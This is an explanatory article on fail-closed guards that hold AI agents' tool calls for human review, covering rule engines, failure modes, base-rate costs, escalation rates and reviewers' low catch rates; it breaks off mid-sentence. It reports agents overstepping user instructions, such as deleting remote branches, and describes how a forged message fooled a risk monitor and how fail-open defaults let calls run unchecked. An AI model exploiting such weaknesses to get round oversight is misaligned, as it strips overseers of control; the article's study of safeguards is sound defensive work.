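# Fail-closed guards for AI agents: what it costs to send uncertain actions to people

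## What is a fail-closed guard, and what does it cost to run?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that acts on other software through tool calls, such as running a shell command, editing a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. Many organisations put a guard between the agent and its tools. The guard is software that checks each proposed action before it runs and returns one of three answers. *Allow* lets the action run, *deny* stops it, and *escalate* holds it until a human reviewer approves or rejects it. A fail-closed guard blocks or holds an action whenever it cannot reach a decision, while a fail-open guard lets the action run.

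The names of the three answers vary by product. Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, calls them `allow`, `deny` and `ask_user`, according to Google's *Policy engine* documentation. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask a person for approval at run time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces failing closed to "fail-safe defaults", a principle of secure system design that Saltzer and Schroeder set out decades ago. In Tallam's version, an action goes ahead only if every applicable layer of enforcement actively performs its function.

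### One action, from proposal to outcome

A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and a remote branch sits on the team's shared server. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes. Nothing in the case is malicious, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

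A guard placed in front of this call receives the tool's name and exact arguments and compares them with its rule base, the full set of written rules by which it decides. In Gemini CLI, each rule has conditions, a decision and a priority, and the matching rule with the highest priority wins. The priority is a base number for whoever wrote the rule (4 for the user, 5 for an administrator) plus the rule's own number divided by 1,000. A user's rule numbered 100 therefore scores 4.100 and loses to an administrator's rule numbered 20, which scores 5.020. Under one of Google's sample rules, the guard asks the user before running any command that starts with `git`, so with that rule in force it escalates the deletion.

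Other guards would handle the deletion differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever is left to a person, so nobody needs to have foreseen this command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that applies the written rules, allows reads and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to a second model for classification. Its default rules, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, list the deletion of remote branches under "Git Destructive". Anthropic's verdict on this case is to block the deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

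An action can end up in front of a person for several reasons:

- A rule explicitly says to ask.
- No rule matches, and the guard sends leftovers to a person.
- A rule matches, but the guard has some reason for doubt. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation when a shell command redirects its output, even if a rule covers the command, unless that rule also permits redirection.
- Something broke, such as a classifier that timed out. Many guards deny here instead of asking.
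- The agent keeps hitting the wall. In interactive sessions, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Low confidence is the least reliable of these triggers if it is based on a model's score. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes a research deployment that halted every tool call that a monitoring model rated 3 out of 10 or higher for risk. When its developers attacked it with a forged user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold, so no person would have seen them.

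Once the guard escalates an action to a person, it has to hold the action and preserve the agent's progress. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents a toolkit in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a saved state. The developer's application collects the approval or rejection and resumes the same run from that state, even hours later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending request, continues with other tasks, and gets a notification when the decision arrives.

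What the reviewer sees matters a lot. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage server clusters, in which the reviewer sees who made the request, the rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change. For the branch deletion, the preview would list the branches about to be deleted from the server, which is probably the only item that would make the misunderstanding obvious.

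An approval can become outdated before the action runs. For example, a colleague might push new work to one of the branches due to be deleted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a fingerprint of the tool and its arguments and lets it expire, so the agent cannot use it for a different action. But the fingerprint stays the same when only the branch's contents change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check when the action is dispatched. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, its system identified 15 approvals that later facts had invalidated. It held 14 of the affected actions before they ran and compensated for one that had already taken effect. A comparison system rechecked none of the 15 because it was designed to check each approval only once.

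If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal, ideally with a reason. Claude Code's classifier returns its own denials the same way, with an added instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. After a refusal, the agent can then often retry and continue with the rest of the task.

### When no answer comes

The choice between failing closed and failing open arises both when the guard itself fails and when the guard works but the reviewer doesn't respond. An operator who handles one case correctly can still get the other wrong.

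*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of a failing guard. It tests Oathpost, whose decision service writes each decision to a database before answering and returns an error if it cannot. Operators configure Oathpost by role, the identity under which an agent acts. Each role has a mode, which is either `enforce`, where the policy takes effect, or `observe`, where the guard records what it would have denied but lets the call run. Each role also has a fail mode, which sets what the agent's side does when no answer comes back. `closed` refuses the call, while `open_with_alert` runs it and leaves a marker that it ran unchecked.

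The product's documentation recommends `closed` for every enforcing role, but the default is `open_with_alert`. An operator who writes a strict policy without changing this setting will have a guard that fails open.

Shaw killed one component at a time for 20 seconds of each 60-second run, five runs per component, with these results:

| Component killed | Enforcing role, `closed`: calls refused | Observing role, `open_with_alert`: calls run without waiting for a decision |
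|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Decision service | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Cache | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

No call under the `closed` setting ran without a recorded *allow*. The calls it refused were harmless, since all 3,000 calls by the enforcing role went through when nothing was broken. Everything ran on one laptop and the workload included no escalations, so the rates are unlikely to hold far beyond this setup, but the tradeoff between stopping unapproved calls and refusing harmless ones is general.

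Overload has the same effect as a crash. Oathpost's decision worker accepts up to 64 requests at once and rejects the next with the same error it returns when it is down. If the guard is set to fail open, a flood of requests is enough to let some actions through unchecked once the retries run out.

Like Oathpost, Claude Code has a permissive default for hooks, which are policy scripts that operators can attach themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that crashes, times out or never starts usually does not stop the action, which continues through the ordinary permission checks. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not block the action either; it has to exit with code 2. Setting `onFailure` to "block" reverses this. Claude Code's own classifier fails closed, so the action does not run if the classifier returns no verdict.

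The argument for failing closed is that wrongly allowing an action can do more harm than wrongly blocking it. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a guard that checks what developers type into coding agents for passwords and confidential data. It blocks on a timeout, a network error, an unreadable reply or an unrecognised answer. They reason that a leak can't be undone, while a wrongly blocked developer is only inconvenienced. That seems right for passwords, but the argument is weaker where blocking an action does damage of its own, as when an agent is in the middle of repairing a broken service.

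Zabolotnii gives the principle an exact form. Each mandatory check $g$ returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or $\bot$ (unknown), and the guard permits an action only if its policy has selected the step "act" and every check has returned 1:

$$\text{Permit} = [\delta = \text{act}] \wedge \bigwedge_{g} \, [g = 1]$$

A fail-closed guard blocks an action when a check's result is unknown, just as it does when the check fails. The usual alternative adds up weighted risk signals and permits any action whose total is below a threshold, so low risk on other signals can outweigh high risk on one. In a software vendor's introductory example, an 85% likelihood that a message is requesting credentials adds only 0.38 to the total, well below the 0.6 needed to quarantine it.

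However, the strict rule let through 35 of the 79 planted faults in 124 test cases that another company's model had written blind, because no check existed for them. Failing closed only helps when the guard detects uncertainty, so it doesn't stop a faulty action that the guard confidently classifies as safe.

A guard that holds an action but approves it when the reviewer doesn't respond in time has failed open, even if it is configured to fail closed. Zabolotnii requires missing or late review to lead to a deferral or a stop. The operator must also specify the reviewer's role, the deadline and the acceptable queue length in advance, and a named reviewer with no time to review does not count. OpenAI likewise advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable. Whether the agent works at all therefore depends partly on staffing.

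Unattended runs are the extreme case because nobody is there to ask. Gemini CLI treats `ask_user` as `deny` when it runs non-interactively. Claude Code's scripted runs start in a mode that refuses any call needing approval unless the operator has arranged the approval beforehand, for instance with an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without asking. In these runs the guard can only allow or deny an action, so the decision falls to whoever wrote the rules, perhaps months earlier and without this action in mind.

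Products also differ in how they handle an unattended run that is repeatedly blocked. Anthropic's engineering post described ending the process, while its current documentation describes letting the agent keep working after the blocked action fails. Letting the agent continue saves more of the work, but it also gives a misdirected agent more attempts.

### Who reviews, and who pays

The reviewer may be the agent's own user or a member of staff who works through a queue. *Native ask*, a documentation page for Rampart, a small guard for coding agents, describes a setting for each. One puts the question in the user's session. The other, which Rampart recommends for automated agents, sends it to a separate dashboard.

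The user knows better than anyone else what "clean up old branches" was supposed to mean, but they also want the task finished, and every prompt delays it. Wang and colleagues point out that a request as ordinary as "refactor the authentication module" can set off dozens of prompts. These interrupt the user's real work, while the harm from a bad approval may fall on colleagues, since the branches may be theirs. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of prompts.

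With a staffed review queue, the employer pays for the reviewers' hours and the user waits. Staff can bring authority or expertise that the user lacks. In Zabolotnii's example, only a credentialed clinician may approve a medication order. But staff have to infer the user's intention from the request. They also gain little from the finished task and may be blamed for a bad approval, which should make them more willing to refuse, though a manager who counts cases per hour pushes them toward approval. Some products now use a model instead of a person as the reviewer.

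A guard can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a harmless action that the guard denies or escalates. A miss is a harmful action that the guard or the reviewer lets through. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the agent's proposed actions that are harmful.

Park and colleagues' results show why. They tested a guard on 927 prompts, of which 368 contained something sensitive. The guard caught 355 of those and wrongly blocked 17 harmless prompts, so about one in 22 blocked prompts was a false alarm. Suppose instead that only one prompt in 1,000 is sensitive, a hypothetical rate less favorable to the guard. With the same error rates, the guard would catch about 97 of the 100 sensitive prompts in 100,000 and block around 3,000 harmless ones, or about 31 false alarms for every real catch.

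A fail-closed guard therefore has four costs that matter:

1. the labour of reviewing escalated actions
2. the delay to the agent's work while an action waits
3. the harmless actions that the guard blocks
4. the harmful actions that an inattentive reviewer approves

A guard's computing time is small compared with the time a person takes to respond. Oathpost answered in a median of 28 milliseconds at light load, and Park and colleagues' classifier in 669 milliseconds. A person takes seconds at best, or the whole night if they are asleep.

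An operator can usually reduce one of these costs only by increasing another. Denying doubtful actions saves the reviewer's time but blocks more of the agent's legitimate work. Escalating them lets that work go ahead, but it takes the reviewer's time and delays the agent. It also fills the queue with requests that are nearly all harmless, and a reviewer who has just approved 30 of those in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

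## How many cases reach a person?

Because harmful actions are rare, the number of harmless requests a reviewer sees for each harmful one depends mainly on how often the guard flags harmless actions, and much less on how well it catches harmful ones. Axelsson (2000) worked this out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that searches computer logs for break-ins, and the same arithmetic applies to guards for AI agents.

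### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents propose 200,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The guard flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, and it escalates everything it flags. In one day:

- The agents propose 20 harmful actions, and the guard flags 19 of them.
- They propose 199,980 harmless actions, and the guard flags about 2,000 of those.
- The reviewers receive about 2,019 cases, of which 0.9% are harmful.
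- At two minutes each, the cases take 67 hours to review.

That is a full day's work for more than eight people. Each would decide about 240 cases, of which about two would be harmful.

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the share of harmful actions that the guard flags, and $f$ for the share of harmless actions that it flags. The escalation rate $e$ is then

$$e = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

and the harmful share of the queue is $\pi d / e$. In the example, the first term adds about 0.01 percentage points to the escalation rate and the second adds 1. Improving the guard to catch every harmful action would put one more case a day in the queue. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would shrink the queue to about 219 cases and seven hours of work, with nearly 9% of the cases harmful. For half of the queue to be harmful, the guard could flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

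Anthropic measured a 0.4% false alarm rate for Claude Code's classifier on its own employees' tool calls, so the example's 1% rate is plausible. At 0.4%, sending every flagged action in the example to a person would still require about 27 hours of review a day.

The base rate of one harmful action in 10,000 is harder to defend with data. Vendors' accounts suggest that harmful actions are rare, but they don't give a rate per action. Anthropic's test set of real cases in which Claude Code overstepped its instructions had only 52 entries. OpenAI and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, both added synthetic cases to their tests because ordinary use contained too few dangerous ones. The workload barely depends on the base rate, though. With one harmful action in 1,000, the queue in the example would hold about 2,190 cases, and with one in 100,000 it would hold about 2,000. The harmful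 share of the queue would fall much more, from almost 9% to about 0.1%.

Axelsson's example was a small site that logs a million records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, would put evidence of an attack in 20 of them. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would have stopped paying attention. The base-rate fallacy in the paper's title is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

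The prediction about attention was the weaker part of Axelsson's argument in 2000, because Axelsson found no experiments on people who monitor for intrusions and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. The arithmetic has held up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

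Axelsson also expected the imbalance to get worse, because faster computers write more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders. This is less clear for agents, because many harmful agent actions are the agent's own mistakes, which increase as it does more work. The base rate could therefore stay about the same. But the queue would still grow with the number of actions, so an operator who doubles the agents' workload would need roughly twice as many reviewers.

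### When is asking worth the cost?

A guard with three answers needs two cut-offs, one between allowing and escalating and another between escalating and denying. The theory starts with Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. This literature calls declining the "reject option", which is confusing here because a rejected item is left undecided, like an action that is escalated rather than denied.

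Suppose the machine must answer yes or no. A wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and declining costs $c$. If $p$ is the probability that "yes" is correct, then answering yes has an expected cost of $1-p$, answering no costs $p$, and declining costs $c$ whatever the truth is. The machine should pick the cheapest of the three. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the result as two cut-offs:

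$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } p > 1-c \\ \text{decline} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1-c \\ \text{no} & \text{if } p < c \end{cases}$$

When the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error ($c = 0.2$), the machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. If the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error, the machine never declines, because guessing has a lower expected penalty.

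Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is a poor fit for a guard. Yao's work on "three-way decisions", listed in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, keeps the three outcomes (accept, reject or defer) but computes the two thresholds from the costs of the outcomes. For language-model agents, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule with one threshold. The agent should escalate when its confidence is below $1 - c_\ell / c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's labour and $c_w$ is the cost of a wrong action. If a mistake costs ten times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident. This rule has no option to deny an action, and it does not count the cost of mistakes made by the person who answers.

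A guard's rule needs both. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, $L$ the loss if a harmful action runs, $D$ the cost of denying a harmless action, $c$ the cost of one review, and $m$ the reviewer's miss rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves. The expected costs are:

| Guard's answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $pL$ |
| Deny | $(1-p)D$ |
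| Escalate | $c + pmL$ |

The last line assumes that the reviewer never rejects a harmless action. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when $c + pmL < pL$, and cheaper than denying when $c + pmL < (1-p)D$. Solving each inequality for $p$ gives the range in which the guard should ask:

$$\frac{c}{(1-m)L} \; < \; p \; < \; \frac{D-c}{D+mL}$$

Below the range the guard should allow the action, and above it the guard should deny.

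In an invented example, a harmful action costs $10,000, a wrong denial costs $20, and a review costs $2, which pays for two minutes of someone who earns $60 an hour. These values are not far-fetched for a coding agent.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Asking is cheapest if the chance of harm is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% and 90% |
| 10% | 0.02% and 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.04% and 0.36% |
| 86.4% | 0.15% and 0.21% |
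| 90% | never |

The number of cases that reach a person drops most when the reviewer goes from perfect to missing a tenth of the harmful cases. If an action has a 5% chance of being harmful, sending it to the imperfect reviewer leaves an expected loss of $50, while denying it costs about $19. When a mistake is that expensive, even a good reviewer isn't reliable enough for the more suspicious cases, so the guard should deny them without asking.

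The 86.4% in the table is the measured share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers approved when the commands were planted in their sessions. With such a reviewer, asking is rarely the cheapest option, and it saves very little when it is. At a 0.2% chance of harm, allowing and denying each cost about 20 dollars, and asking costs about 19.30. Asking about the same action costs 4 dollars with the reviewer who misses 10%.

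For the queue of 2,019 cases, the rule's result depends heavily on the reviewer. On average, a flagged action has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. If the guard denied all of them, the wrong denials would cost about 40,000 dollars a day. Sending them to reviewers who miss 10% of harmful actions would cost about 23,000, including the harm from the two or so they miss. With reviewers who miss 86.4%, the total would be about 168,000, not much below the 190,000 cost of letting all 19 harmful actions run. These estimates treat every flagged action as equally suspicious. A guard with a useful risk score could do better by denying the riskiest actions and sending the rest to reviewers.

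Of the invented costs, the cost of a wrong denial affects these conclusions more than the loss from a harmful action. Changing the loss mostly moves the range of chances of harm in which a reviewer is worth asking. At 1,000 dollars instead of 10,000, the range for a reviewer who misses 86.4% is about 1.5% to 2%, still very narrow. If the agent usually recovers from a denial by finding another way to do the task, a wrong denial might cost 5 dollars instead of 20. The upper limit for the reviewer who misses 10% then falls from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the reviewer who misses 86.4% is never worth asking. Delay also makes reviews less worthwhile, because $c$ has to include the agent's waiting time as well as the reviewer's wages. Once a review costs more than a wrong denial, the guard should never escalate.

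*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) drops the assumption that reviewers err in only one direction. If a reviewer is equally likely to be wrong on harmful and harmless cases, some harmless actions sent for review will be denied. For the guard in the example, a reviewer who refused 3% of harmless actions would add only about 60 cents per case.

Yu and colleagues also derive a test of whether a reviewer improves accuracy. The reviewer has to be right more often than the machine *on the cases that the machine sends*. They checked this on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. The predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%. Accuracy counts every error equally, so a guard's operator would still need the cost rule, but the test is a useful first check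 because it requires no estimate of $L$ or $D$.

The harder problem is that a guard has to estimate $p$, and the cut-offs are at probabilities so low that estimates are poor. Yu and colleagues had this problem with much less extreme numbers. They counted a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm as being as bad as 3. With a perfect reviewer, the system should send a day it has classified as safe to review whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. For days it has classified as dangerous, the cut-off is 33%. They trained a separate model to estimate the chance of error, and it ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did. But it had only 1,195 training examples from which to estimate risks around 1%. Using its estimates, the system sent 44% of days to review, against 31% under Chow's rule, and had a higher total loss (0.567 against 0.416 review-equivalents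 per day).

A guard that follows the rule above has to place its cut-off at 0.02%, fifty times lower. Telling a 0.15% chance of harm from a 0.21% chance means telling 1.5 harmful actions per 1,000 from 2.1, which would take many thousands of labelled cases for each level of the score. Probably no operator could reliably aim for a range that narrow. *Act or Escalate?* proves that, under its own rule, the expected cost rises as the agent's confidence gets further from the true probability.

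The choice of test cases can also distort the cut-off. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that could only allow or escalate. The penalty was 1 for escalating a safe action and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. If only those two kinds of action are considered, the guard should escalate anything with more than a 2% chance of deserving a block. On 125 hand-labelled actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, and the guard could avoid all misses only by escalating nearly every safe action too. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 penalty ratio drives this result. The test set also contributes, because it was deliberately difficult and two-thirds of its actions needed approval or blocking. An operator who chose a cut-off on such a set and applied it to ordinary work would probably overwhelm the reviewers.

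### How often do deployed agents ask?

OpenAI has published enough to calculate an escalation rate for Codex, its coding agent. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for actions outside the sandbox, such as reaching the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer, a second model that makes this decision in place of the user. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions escalated to it. Across all actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox, the effective approval rate was 99.93%.

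Let $x$ be the share of actions that crossed the sandbox boundary. If every action inside the sandbox counts as approved, then all of the unapproved actions come from that share:

$$x \,(1 - 0.991) = 1 - 0.9993 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.0007}{0.009} \approx 0.078$$

So about 8% of Codex's actions crossed the boundary. Because the published rates are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 7% to 9%. The calculation also assumes that both rates describe the same traffic, which may not be exactly right. Trębacz and colleagues say they measured acceptance against requests that users had approved, so the sample may leave out refused ones.

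Their illustration of 10,000 actions gives a similar answer:

- 9,280 actions stay inside the sandbox.
- 720 go to the automated reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7.
- After 4 of the denials, the agent continues in a safer way.
- After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. At that rate, people at the company with 200,000 actions a day would have to answer 14,400 requests a day. At two minutes each, that would take 480 hours, seven times as much as in the base-rate example. Users presumably answer most requests much faster than that, which is part of the problem. With the automated reviewer, people would get about 60 requests a day, or two hours of work, and everything else would depend on the model's judgement.

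The 8% mostly reflects where OpenAI drew the boundary, rather than how often Codex does something risky. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings the company uses for its own staff. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Separate rules let common harmless commands, such as viewing a list of proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. Each extra allowed domain or command lowers the escalation rate without making the agent safer or more dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios vary with the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings.

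The automated reviewer denied 0.9% of escalated actions, which matches the 0.9% figure for harmful cases in the base-rate example only by coincidence. The reviewer probably denied some harmless actions and may have approved some harmful ones, so its denial rate does not confirm the example's figure.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code. Wang and colleagues cite the company's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts as a result, which means that without a sandbox the agent had asked about six times as often for the same work.

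Other published counts are hard to compare because each uses a different unit. The most direct are per user. According to Anthropic, developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day through Claude Code's permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports, describes people who let the agent run everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These counts fit OpenAI's rate reasonably well. At 8%, an agent reaches 100 prompts after about 1,250 actions, which is plausible for a day of heavy use. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) saw no way to go through all the requests.

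A guard that asks about fewer kinds of action can send far fewer requests per task. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval designs on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The designs averaged 0.75 prompts per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the group of tasks. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the result shows how often such a guard would ask on these tasks but gives little evidence of how people would respond.

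*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Before Auto-review, some of Cursor's business customers had seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Fewer than 4% of all actions reach a person through the classifier, because it reviews only a small share of them and the agent can often continue after a block by choosing a safer step. The payroll company Gusto finds a classifier denial in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions, but a denial doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone.

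Averages also combine users who see every approval prompt with users who see none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Interventions include corrections and other input, so they are not a count of approval requests.

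The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through Anthropic's programming interface. A model judged 73% of them to have some human involvement, which Anthropic considers an upper bound, and only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a guard that sent only irreversible actions to people would still produce 1,600 requests a day for the company with 200,000 daily actions. Reviewing them would take 53 hours at two minutes each, and most of the emails among them would be fine to send.

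## Do reviewers stop the dangerous request?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

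Anthropic published the totals and the two cells in which tester and classifier disagreed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Having them review every command it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

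Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it announced in the same post. The post doesn't list the commands or explain who chose them. If they came from the categories the classifier targets, the 89% overstates the classifier's performance, though it is close to the 83% Anthropic had measured earlier on its 52 real cases of overstepping. This problem affects the testers' score less, because a command that is easy for the classifier should, if anything, be easy for people too.

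The artificial setting could have made the testers either more or less careful than developers at work. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. But the testers had no code or colleagues of their own to protect, and a developer with a production database at stake would probably look harder. The lack of stakes seems to have had the larger effect, so 13.6% may well be too low for developers at work.

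Each tester saw only one dangerous command. That is enough to estimate the average catch rate, 13.6%, to within about two points, but not to show how much testers differ. Everyone might catch one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might read every prompt. In the second case, an employer could improve the catch rate a lot by choosing reviewers carefully. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people. Unless the study set the timing at random, fast clickers would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the fall.

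Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, and someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request. This agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Also, if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more readily, that by itself would lower the auto mode percentage.

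Other planted-error studies found higher catch rates, but still well below half. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects (39%), although the instructions had warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They were in a much better position than someone answering a prompt in the middle of other work, because they could run the code and question the agent for as long as they liked.

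*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied simulated permission decisions with 113 participants and found that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's task.

### Why people miss it

Habituation means responding less to a prompt after seeing it many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research showing that people paid less attention to security dialogs after repeated exposure. Its own survey of 107 software practitioners is consistent with this, as 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice that they have stopped reading.

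Isolating habituation requires separating exposure from everything else that changes during a session. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the effect of a decision tool at step $t$ into two parts:

$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the tool's effect on someone who has used it all along, $\delta_t$ is its immediate effect without that history, and $\Delta_t$ is what the earlier exposure adds. For permission prompts, measuring $\Delta_t$ would mean comparing people who reach the same point in a session after five prompts with people who reach it after fifty. Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts also includes the effects of tiredness and boredom.

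The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). When they cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later experiments found the effect in airport security officers and trained radiologists, and drivers also notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

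*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in the field as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although the rarity of targets is unlikely to be the only cause.

Permission prompts are more like these screening tasks than like the older vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a reviewer who misses a dangerous command usually had time to read it.

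One reason for the extra misses is that people stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how observers who expect rare targets inspect less of the image before answering that there is no target. Someone who reads the first word of a long shell command and clicks "approve" may also be stopping too soon. However, Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

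People also seem to demand more evidence when they expect a target to be rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the experimenters had told them the rate in advance.

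Some of this shift makes sense for a reviewer who just wants to be right as often as possible. If a share $h$ of the requests that reach them is harmful, they should refuse a request only if what they see is at least $(1-h)/h$ times as likely in a harmful request as in a harmless one. This factor is 1 when half of the requests are harmful. In the earlier example, where 19 of the 2,019 requests in the queue were harmful, it is about 105, so the reviewer needs much stronger evidence of harm to refuse.

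A reviewer who cares about costs should use a different threshold. With $D$ and $L$ again as the costs of a wrong denial and of a harmful action, the rule is to refuse when

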